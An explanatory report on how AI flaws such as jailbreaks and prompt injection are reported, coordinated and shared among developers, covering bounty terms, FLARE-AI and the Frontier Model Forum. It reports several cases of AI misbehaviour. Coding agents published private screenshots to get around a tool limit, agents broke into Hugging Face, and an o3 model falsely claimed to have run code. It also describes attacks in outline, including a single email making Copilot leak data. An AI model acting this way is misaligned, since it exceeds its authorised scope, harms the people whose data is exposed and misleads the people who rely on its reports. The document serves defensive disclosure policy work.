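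Ordinary software has a version of this problem, as with the image library, but a company can search its own products for the shared component. Because attacks can transfer between AI models, two chatbots that share no code or supplier may still have the same weakness, and the only way to find out is to try the attack on both. CERT/CC normally relies on vendors to check their own products. An AI coordinator would probably need to do some of that testing itself to know whom to warn.

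### Partial fixes and released weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, but the change may not remove the flaw. CSET warned that patches for machine-learning flaws are often partial and make the system perform worse, and wanted disclosures to focus more on limiting harm. Developers can retrain the model, or add a filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic tested such a filter in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The filter cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but increased refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Some of those refusals would affect people with legitimate questions, such as vaccine researchers. In a public trial in February 2025, one participant still found a universal jailbreak.

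Google and its critics disagree about how quickly developers can make such repairs. Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both may be right, since a filter can stop a known family of attacks quickly while the model behind it remains just as likely to answer any attack that gets through. The quick repair matters more for an embargo. A coordinator could ask the developer to get the attack's success rate below an agreed level, test reworded versions, and check how many harmless requests the filter now blocks.

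None of this works well once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download. DeepSeek, one of the companies CERT/CC warned in 2025, releases the weights of many of its models. It can change its own chatbot but not the copies on other people's computers, and those people can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. People who run old software are usually the ones at risk from its unfixed flaws, but someone who keeps an old version of an open model may be the attacker. A coordinator might then do more good by warning whoever can block the attacker's next step, such as a DNA supplier, than by waiting for a new version of the model.

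### When the proof is the danger

Publishing a jailbreak after a fix is riskier than publishing a coding mistake after a fix, because the jailbreak may still work, with small changes, on the repaired model. It may also work on a competitor's model that has no fix yet, or on released weights that will never get one. A coordinator could publish a general account and restrict access to the exact prompts, similar to how Microsoft and IBBIS handled the altered toxins.

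The flaw is also harder to demonstrate safely. A finder who can take over a computer traditionally proves it by opening its calculator app, which harms nobody. A weapons jailbreak has no obvious equivalent, because the best evidence that the safeguard failed is the dangerous answer itself. CSET wanted disclosures of machine-learning flaws to include more working exploits, because attacks that succeeded in a laboratory often ignored practical problems such as changing light or noisy data. That advice is sensible for a camera that misreads a road sign, but following it for a weapons jailbreak would mean sending hazardous instructions to everyone who handles the report.

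Barton-Cooper responsibly redacted the evidence in his report to SpaceXAI, but a recipient can't check whether blacked-out instructions would work. A finder could instead send only the prompts over a secure channel and let the developer's specialists generate the answer. If the developer blocks a harmless topic for testing, the finder could demonstrate the technique on that topic.

Some evidence is illegal to possess. Longpre and colleagues discuss child sexual abuse material as a strict-liability case, meaning that good intentions are no defence. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce it may commit a crime if the test succeeds, and another by attaching the image to a report. Of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this, though their own form, FLARE-AI, also does. People need to see such guidance before they reach the upload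 button. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised organisations test models for this material, which would help those organisations but not members of the public who come across it.

### Failures without an attacker

In September 2026, PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* recorded an unintended leak. AI coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, had published more than 13,000 internal screenshots in public repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They did this to get around a limitation in their tools. The screenshots exposed billing records, treasury screens and unreleased features from more than 300 organisations. Most were under developers' personal accounts, where an employer might never think to look.

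Removing the screenshots deals with the incident, but the agents' tendency to publish private files is a flaw that could cause another. Security channels can be a poor place to report it. Cattell and colleagues consider the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability too narrow for many AI flaws. The person who found this flaw would also have nothing to write on a form that requires an explanation of how an attacker would exploit it.

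She can still supply good evidence of what happened if she has the agent's instructions and permissions, a timed log of its actions, and the result. These can show that the agent exceeded its authorised scope, if someone had written that scope down. She could also repeat the task in a test account with an explicit ban on publishing files. Clearer instructions may be enough if the agent obeys the ban, but the developer has a more serious problem if it publishes the files anyway.

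Evidence about the cause of a flaw is much harder to get from outside. In April 2025 Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have done things it couldn't do, such as running code on a laptop of its own. Anyone could show that the claims were false, but they were harder to explain. Transluce suggested that training might have rewarded correct answers without teaching the model to admit its limits. Another possibility was that the system discarded the model's hidden reasoning between turns, so the model had no record of how it had reached an answer and made something up when a user asked. The first explanation would call for different training, and the second perhaps for a change to the software around the model. Only OpenAI had the training records and hidden reasoning needed to check these explanations.

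Calling a model's false statement "deception" implies a purpose that a transcript alone rarely proves. A careful report would describe the statement, show how often it recurs and label any explanation as a guess. The developer's explanation also needs checking, since a company has an interest in calling a failure an isolated bug, and a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it acted. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could see an intrusion on its own servers, but the message board the agents had used was inside OpenAI. An intermediary could confirm the behaviour by itself, but to confirm the cause it would need the developer's logs, or access to the model that ordinary users don't have.

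### What CERT/CC learned

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023 to analyse threats and incidents that involve AI and to research how to respond to them (*Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*). The team concentrates on systems that matter to defence and national security. It counts ordinary software flaws in AI products as AI vulnerabilities, along with weaknesses in the models and flaws that allow a combined attack on the software and the models.

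Two early CERT/CC cases were closer to ordinary software flaws than to jailbreaks. In one, some graphics processors let a program read data that another program had left in memory, which could include parts of a chatbot's answers. In the other, a feature of Keras, a toolkit for building models, allowed a malicious model file to run an attacker's code. CERT/CC could handle both much as it would handle the flaw in the image library.

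*Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024), by Householder and colleagues, describes the centre's experience. McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill had presented AISIRT's first lessons at the RSA security conference that May. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, they said that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" and that mature security processes should evolve to include them. They also found that AI systems' complexity made reports harder to sort and diagnose, and that adequate tools for finding the flaws didn't exist yet. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

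The cases have since moved closer to the models themselves, as the two jailbreaks in 2025 show. In July 2026 the university announced that reports from FLARE-AI could go directly into VINCE, where CERT/CC and AISIRT would review them. McIlvenny said they could then issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes to inform every affected vendor. The announcement promotes the university's own work and gives no results. The analysts will also have other reports competing for their time. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held that month, participants complained of duplicate reports, false positives and flaws that AI tools had invented. Analysts with that workload won't be eager to review a jailbreak that takes 99 attempts to confirm.

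### How much fits existing practice?

Many specialists would rather extend cybersecurity's existing system to AI than build another. CSET's *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* recommends that researchers and companies experiment with applying current security processes to AI, and *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, also favours using cybersecurity's disclosure policies. One argument, which *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) sets out alongside the opposite view, is that flaws should be judged by their outcome. On this view, if an attacker can steal a customer's files by giving an AI system persuasive text, the flaw should be treated much like a coding mistake that allows the same theft.

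This works well for the software around a model. In September 2026, PointGuard AI listed a flaw in an official toolkit for connecting AI models to outside services. The flaw let a malicious server steal login credentials, and it has a location, a list of users and presumably a patch. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 CVE records from 2018 to 2025 that directly affect AI systems, 2,130 of them from 2025. The catalogue can therefore hold many AI flaws, but this count doesn't measure what share of all AI flaws fit in it, because it leaves out those that never received a CVE number.

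Even prompt injection can fit the process used to report software flaws. In 2025 the security company Aim privately reported that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data. Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers, and the flaw received a CVE number before Aim published. The security harm was clear and one company could fix the product, so nobody had to determine what was wrong inside the model.

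The argument is weaker for a jailbreak that produces weapons guidance, and weaker still for an agent that exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved. The AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* proposes the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for such flaws, but describes the process as untested. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* examined 264 AI companies and found that only 16% specified which AI issues they would accept, while 44% didn't mention AI at all.

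Most flaws in AI products probably don't need a separate reporting system, and creating one for all of them would give finders one more address to choose from. It makes more sense for a coordinator to ask at the start whether a flaw is in ordinary code or in the model's behaviour, and to change its procedure for the second kind as follows.

| Assumption in software disclosure | AI case | Required change |
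|---|---|---|
| The flaw has an identifiable location | An assistant obeys instructions hidden in an email | Ask both the model's developer and the product's maker what they can change |
| Others can reproduce it | A jailbreak works in 3 of 100 attempts | Record the version, time, settings, attempts and successes |
| It belongs to a known list of products | Text found using open models also defeats commercial chatbots | Test other developers' models as well as tracing products built on the first |
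| A patch removes it | A filter stops most jailbreaks and some legitimate requests; released weights stay as they are | Agree on an acceptable success rate, retest with variations, and warn other defenders if nobody can recall the model |
| Publication after the patch is safe | Weapons guidance stays dangerous, and the jailbreak may work elsewhere | Publish a general account and restrict prompts and outputs |
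| Harm requires an attacker | Coding agents publish private screenshots | Accept reports without an exploit, and seek the developer's logs to establish the cause |

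## Where can an outside researcher report an AI flaw today?

In late 2026, an outside researcher who has recorded her prompts, the model's version and the success rate can choose from more than a dozen reporting channels, but few of the organisations that run them want reports of jailbreaks.

### Twelve channels compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for the FLARE-AI paper. Four belong to AI developers (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI). The rest belong to coordinators such as CERT/CC or to groups that collect reports of AI failures, such as the AI Incident Database. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including company staff who receive reports and security researchers who file them.

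Existing channels for reporting AI flaws are hard to find, and their scope is unclear. They collect inconsistent details, and their operators rarely pass reports on. Most give no guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess.

Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, or which route suited which flaw. OpenAI has several forms that could cover the same problem, so a researcher may pick the wrong one. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three of them in its AI bounty, and sends complaints about content elsewhere.

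The forms also vary widely in length. MITRE's form for attacks on AI systems has 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form has seven. Finders told the team they wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detail, so either length is defensible. Leaving out a question that every recipient needs answered is harder to justify. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, which a company would want to know when deciding which report to read first.

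Besides CERT/CC, only Anthropic's security form and the AI Incident Database accepted anonymous reports. Nine of the 12 systems have some route to publication, and eight have a process on paper for sharing reports with other organisations. Those eight include the security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the team found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors or make them public.

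Surveys like this go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic has since closed the security-flaw programme on HackerOne that the team studied and moved its reports to a new programme. FLARE-AI's directory of 15 reporting systems will also need regular checks.

### Filing a report with FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, the team's own form, accepts flaws in any general-purpose AI system. Suppose the imagined researcher with the weapons jailbreak decides to use it.

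The researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If she answers yes to the last question, the form directs her to the authorities that handle such material and blocks the ordinary submission. Child-safety experts had warned the team that a reporting tool could otherwise end up distributing illegal images.

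The other two answers sort reports into four types: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. The researcher's jailbreak hasn't hurt anyone yet, but a malicious person could use it, so it would presumably count as a vulnerability. She then sees questions about what an attacker would need and could achieve, which someone reporting an accident wouldn't see.

The researcher has to complete six fields on the form and can complete up to 30. The optional ones include the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how reliably it occurs, and her plans to publish. After she names the affected products, the form shows her the usage policies that the flaw may violate.

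FLARE-AI then produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so software can read it. A company's system could pick out the model's version or the planned publication date without anyone retyping them. The team also designed conversions to the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and the CVE catalogue use.

By default, the server stores nothing. The researcher can download the file and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI deliver it. For delivery, the form suggests recipients based on her answers, such as the developers of the models she named, a coordinator and a public database, and she chooses among them. She should probably deselect the public database if she is reporting a weapons jailbreak. The design gives databases only public information and reserves the technical details for developers, but a configuration error could expose those details.

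FLARE-AI receives and routes reports, which are two of an intermediary's functions. Nobody running the form reproduces the flaw, sets an embargo or follows up with a developer who ignores the report. CERT/CC's analysts could do these things for reports that reach them through FLARE-AI, if they have time.

There is little evidence yet on how well FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and described what confused them. The team then made changes, such as adding an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. These sessions probably made FLARE-AI easier to use than its first draft, but they don't show that it is easier than CERT/CC's form or that it gets flaws fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research how it affects the number of reports, how quickly they are sorted and how well recipients coordinate.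 Most of the people they consulted were from North America and Europe.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released their flaw-reporting tool on 1 July as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to engage. Neither article gives the number of reports filed or of flaws fixed as a result.

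### What each developer accepts

The large American developers treat jailbreaks separately from conventional security flaws, such as a bug that gives someone access to another user's account. In the table below, the terms for OpenAI and Anthropic come mainly from the companies' own pages, and the terms for the other three come mainly from Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

| Developer | Conventional security flaw | Jailbreak, open to anyone | Jailbreak, accepted applicants only |
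|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty, up to $20,000 | Feedback form, unpaid | Biology programme, up to $50,000 |
| Anthropic | Bounty | Email; unpaid programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Biology programme, up to $35,000 |
| Google | Bounty | Feedback button or legal complaint form in the product | None reported |
| Meta | Vulnerability programme | None reported | None reported |
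| SpaceXAI | Bounty | Email | None reported |

OpenAI runs its security bounty through Bugcrowd. Its late-2025 terms exclude problems with what a model writes unless they also cause a security problem that OpenAI can verify. In March 2026, OpenAI added a public bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026), covering flaws such as text that hijacks another person's AI agent and makes it leak their data. Jailbreaks are out of scope there too, although OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific fix.

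A hijack has to work at least half the time to qualify for that bounty. This saves OpenAI from investigating flukes, but the threshold is high for an attack that is so easy to repeat. If a malicious email hijacked an agent only 3% of the time, someone who sent it to a thousand users could still expect about 30 victims.

OpenAI pays for biology jailbreaks through a private programme. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* opened in April 2026 and offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to newer models and doubled the reward.

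Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is similar. Anthropic gives participants free access to its latest model and filters so they can try to extract detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Since May 2025, Anthropic (2025) has also accepted reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people come across on social media or public forums.

Anyone can email other jailbreaks to Anthropic, but the right address isn't obvious. The bounty policy that Anthropic posted in May 2026 gives a different address from its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025.

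Anthropic's most open channel resulted from the dispute over Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic made the model available again, it launched a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, along with a draft scale for grading them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies.

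Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because of government pressure, since biology jailbreaks are no less serious but can still be reported only by people who sign an agreement. The timing supports their view. There is also a safety reason to treat biology differently, though, because the list of questions and the model's answers could help an attacker long after Anthropic has blocked the prompt. That would justify keeping those materials secret, but not refusing reports from people who haven't signed the agreement.

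### The unanswered email and Google's objection

A researcher outside the bounty programmes can report a jailbreak to Anthropic by email or to OpenAI through a form, according to the companies' own pages. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say such a researcher has nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer, which seems slightly too strong. But neither route comes with a clear promise of a reply. Anthropic says it will acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but doesn't make clear whether this applies to an emailed jailbreak. OpenAI promises a prompt first response in its security bounty, which doesn't take jailbreaks.

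SpaceXAI is the clearest example of an official reporting channel failing. Under its bounty terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, "model issues" should go to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper sent his chemical-weapon report there and got only an automated reply.

SpaceXAI may have read his message and even fixed the problem without telling him, but he couldn't tell whether the danger had passed. He and Gleave suspect that some companies stay silent because they fear lawsuits, since a record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence later. That is plausible, but an overworked safety team would also explain the silence, and there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

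Google thinks jailbreaks need too much long-term work to suit a disclosure programme, so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and had no way to explain how the jailbreak worked. The alternative was a form for reporting unlawful content, on which Google warns that it may take no action.

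Other companies share Google's view. OpenAI, for example, states in its security terms that model safety issues aren't "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is a decent argument against paying for every jailbreak, since a company could end up buying hundreds of variations on one weakness. But it does little to justify going without a monitored inbox, because a company should want to hear early about a weakness that takes years to fix. OpenAI and Anthropic value some jailbreaks enough to pay tens of thousands of dollars for them.

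### What a finder agrees to keep secret

The private biology programmes have the strictest confidentiality terms. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose any jailbreaks outside the programme, "even resolved ones", or any details of the questions, filters or models they tested. OpenAI's April terms put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' restrictions as indefinite.

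Anthropic, by contrast, may store, share and publish whatever participants submit, for as long as it likes, for safety research, model development and related purposes. It could therefore publish a paper about a jailbreak that its finder isn't allowed to mention.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements stop the public and policymakers from learning how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them. They want narrower agreements, and exceptions that let finders notify governments and other affected developers. This seems a modest request. Another developer can't block a technique it doesn't know about, and it has good reason to keep a working jailbreak of its own model quiet.

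Terms for conventional security flaws are less restrictive. OpenAI asks finders to keep a flaw confidential until its security team authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. Anthropic says it supports finders' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to tell anyone else that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and its policy sets no deadline for giving it.

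The terms that apply to a finder determine whether she may warn a second developer. The biology agreements don't settle this, but in its policy for security flaws, Anthropic asks finders to send a separate report to each affected company and says it will "never attempt to restrict such disclosures". Together with the rule about third parties, this seems to mean that a finder could tell OpenAI about a flaw in ChatGPT but should wait for permission before adding that Claude has it too.

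That rule also creates a problem for intermediaries, because CERT/CC is a third party. Read strictly, it requires someone who finds a security flaw in Anthropic's systems to get the company's written permission before asking CERT/CC for help, even if she wants help because Anthropic isn't answering. Anthropic may not intend this, and it could easily add an exception for recognised coordinators.

Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. A $50,000 reward is presumably one reason. The open channels for jailbreaks pay nothing, so a finder who wants to warn every affected company has to do so at her own expense. Some people may not bother, and others may post their jailbreak on X or sell it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has written that a malicious researcher might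 turn to the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

The imagined researcher could keep her options open by writing to CERT/CC and to each developer's open channel before she signs anything. But she might then lose the reward if she later joins a private programme, because Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks and decides which ones qualify.

### Legal risks and safe harbours

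If a researcher breaks a developer's usage policy while looking for a jailbreak, the developer could close her account or, in principle, sue her. In the United States, prosecutors could also consider charging her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, as saying the policy gave researchers a lot of clarity but "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, testing whether a chatbot leaks other people's data probably counts as security research, but testing whether it gives worse advice to women might not, even though either test could reveal a serious flaw. The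 policy also covers only criminal charges, so it doesn't stop a company from suing.

HackerOne asked the department for guidance on AI and then wrote its own Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support the researcher if someone else does. The second promise matters because an AI flaw often involves several companies. Adoption is voluntary, so a researcher has to check each company's profile on the platform. The field for this safe harbour is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, which suggests but doesn't prove that Anthropic hadn't adopted it.

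Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own safe harbours. OpenAI's is clearer about jailbreaks. Its security bounty doesn't pay for them, but the company explicitly protects research on "model issues" that follows its rules. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who research and disclose vulnerabilities in line with its policy. But it excludes jailbreaks from the programme while inviting people to report them by email, so someone who finds one can't be sure the promise applies. Anthropic probably wouldn't sue someone for emailing one, but cautious researchers and their universities prefer to have that assurance in writing.

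There are other gaps in Anthropic's promise:

- Anthropic alone decides whether a finder acted in good faith.
- It says nothing about closing accounts, which may worry a researcher more than a lawsuit if her work depends on the model.
- It doesn't protect people who live in countries under US sanctions.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that other companies own, so someone testing Claude inside another company's product would need that company's permission as well.

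Both companies also require reports to be unconditional and refuse protection to anyone who uses threats or extortion. That is reasonable when a finder demands money. It is less clear how either company would treat a finder who demands nothing but announces that she will publish in 45 days, as CERT/CC does. If the company hasn't agreed to that date, publishing then would break its confidentiality rule.

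A law could settle some of these questions, but American states have so far focused on developers. Disclose.io is a project that promotes safe harbours, and OpenAI used its template for its bounty policy. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), the project reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI, four of which have become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The ten bills create no offences for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbour for authorised security research that uses an advanced model.

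This gap mainly affects people who use AI to look for flaws in other systems, as Hacktron's researchers did when they used Claude to break into OpenAI's. Disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks will refuse any request that looks like hacking, even when the user has permission to run the test. It calls this an inference and notes that AI companies refused such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Even without a state law requiring it, Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to block penetration testing and bug bounty work until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

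Disclose.io prefers Connecticut's wording, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation. An authorised test therefore isn't one of the dangers the law requires developers to plan for. But a developer in Connecticut can still refuse to help with the test, or treat the person who asked as an attacker.

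## How do competing AI developers warn one another?

A researcher who reports a jailbreak under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to warn other developers, but the company that receives her report could warn them. Six large American developers have agreed to exchange such information. Companies in older industries have done so for decades, usually through an *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC), a membership body that collects threat reports from companies in one industry and shares them with its other members.

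### How an ISAC works

In 1998 a US presidential directive encouraged industries such as banking and electricity to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The financial industry's centre opened the following year and now has thousands of members. ISACs typically vet companies before admitting them, and many charge dues that rise with a member's size.

Suppose criminals send a malicious file to a bank's staff. The bank passes the file to its ISAC and can ask to remain anonymous. The centre's analysts examine the file, remove anything that identifies the bank, and tell the other members how to recognise and block it.

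Anonymity makes it easier for a bank to admit that someone nearly broke in, but it would protect AI developers much less. When only six companies take part, the other five can probably guess whose model was jailbroken, especially if the report includes the model's answers.

Members also need to know whom they may tell. Many ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels from which the sender chooses. British officials devised it in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

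| Label | Who may see the information | What it might cover in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | The exact prompt of a weapons jailbreak |
| Amber + Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Test results for a developer's safety engineers |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | A temporary defence for companies that build on the model |
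| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | A general description of the technique |
| Clear | Anyone | An advisory published after the fix |

The labels have no legal force. Someone who ignores one mainly risks losing the sender's trust, so companies that want more protection sign contracts.

A harder problem is getting members to contribute. Suppose six developers each know of one jailbreak that the others don't. A developer that shares its jailbreak loses 1 unit in staff time and embarrassment, and each company that receives the warning gains half a unit. If all six share, each gains 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 units and loses 1, for a net gain of 1.5. But a developer that keeps quiet while the other five share gains 2.5 and loses nothing. If all six keep quiet for this reason, none of them gains anything. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn made a more general version of this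 argument in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003) and found that companies need some further incentive to overcome free riding.

Use of these exchanges can also collapse. Automated Indicator Sharing is a free exchange that CISA runs for companies and government agencies. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that the volume of threat information shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and linked the drop to the loss of a major contributor. Six developers who deal with one another regularly are in a better position, because they would soon notice a member that receives information without sharing any.

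### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's six members, as of May 2026, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the Forum spent a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. The Forum had already helped pass on some warnings informally. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

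The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities* include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and can include details of who is behind them.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

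The last category goes beyond what a bank would tell its ISAC. If a developer finds that its new model can help with a dangerous task, its competitors' next models may soon be able to do the same, so an early warning would be valuable. But the warning would also show competitors how advanced the model is, which gives the developer a commercial reason to say little.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine purposes for which recipients may use what they learn: detecting threats, training models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, conducting safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. A company that receives a collection of jailbreaks could train a filter on it, but couldn't use it in a sales pitch against the sender. Warning a company outside the group isn't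 on the list either. Some of these limits would be hard to enforce, because safety training and ordinary product development can draw on the same data, and an outsider can't tell from a finished model why its developer included a particular example.

The Forum says it has built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges secure and confidential, protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It gives no details of how they work. Some secrecy is reasonable, since describing the technical system could help someone break into it, but publishing the contract's rules on passing shared information to others would carry less risk.

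### What the members have shared

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for *dual-use prompts*, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. In May, the Forum called the first year's results promising and said the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

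Neither account specifies how many warnings members exchanged, which companies sent them, how quickly recipients responded or how many flaws they fixed. The Forum could publish these details without describing any jailbreaks. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute warnings or two supply the other four. The Forum's statements are still some evidence that developers tell competitors about flaws. Longpre and colleagues had found little such evidence in 2025.

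The dispute over Claude Fable 5 is less encouraging. Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, and its agreement covers jailbreaks. Yet Anthropic said it had only verbal evidence of the jailbreak that researchers at Amazon and other companies had reportedly found. It isn't clear whether Amazon used the Forum's channel. Either it didn't, despite the agreement and the importance of the case, or the channel evidently didn't give Anthropic enough information to settle how serious the jailbreak was.

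Even so, the Forum may be ahead of what some of its members do in cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the three largest cloud businesses, and cloud services can have similar flaws even when they are built independently. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* finds that no mechanism exists for checking whether a flaw in one provider's cloud also affects the others.

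### Is model copying a safety problem?

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. This usually costs much less than building a comparable model from scratch. Companies often distil their own models, but the three developers were trying to stop Chinese competitors from distilling theirs in breach of the terms of service. OpenAI confirmed its involvement, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times reprint, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

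This exchange can be justified on safety grounds because a copy may acquire much of the original model's ability without its safeguards, and if the copier releases the weights, anyone can use it. A company that detects a network of accounts collecting answers to copy its model could help the others recognise the same network. If the accounts are fraudulent, the exchange also fits the agreement's "threats" category fairly well.

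It is just as easy to argue that the companies' motive is commercial. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes them as protecting their commercial edge against rivals that undercut their prices. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. Hsiao reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) that prominent American developers also now build products on openly available Chinese models, which makes it harder to treat those models purely as a security threat.

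Protecting revenue is probably a large part of the motive. Blocking an account that gathers thousands of answers about dangerous viruses is plainly a safety measure, but blocking one that gathers programming answers to train a cheaper competitor mostly protects revenue. Even the second case has some safety value, because a model that programs well can also help hackers. The agreement's limits would mean more if the Forum explained how it distinguishes these cases.

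Members' exchange of information about copying is also poor evidence that they share jailbreaks equally well. Each company loses money when copying succeeds, and catching a copier helps all of them. But warning a competitor about a jailbreak may only save that competitor from embarrassment.

Protection against distillation seems to have been uneven, even though developers share a commercial interest in it. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* cites people with direct knowledge who said that by early December Chinese developers were rushing to copy Google's latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI had cracked down. Google may have had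 the same information as its rivals and acted on it more slowly, or the exchange may not have included what Google needed.

### What competitors may discuss

US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as fixing prices or limiting output. Companies may exchange technical information, but regulators worry when the exchange makes such an agreement easier. In April, uncertainty about the rules was still limiting what AI developers shared about distillation, according to Bloomberg's sources.

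The clearest guidance is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because technical details of an attack differ from prices, costs or business plans. In October 2026, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applied similar reasoning to AI. It likened warnings about a model's vulnerabilities or about malicious users to the exchanges that the agencies approved. It treated discussions of release dates, spending on training or the pace of development as closer to an antitrust violation.

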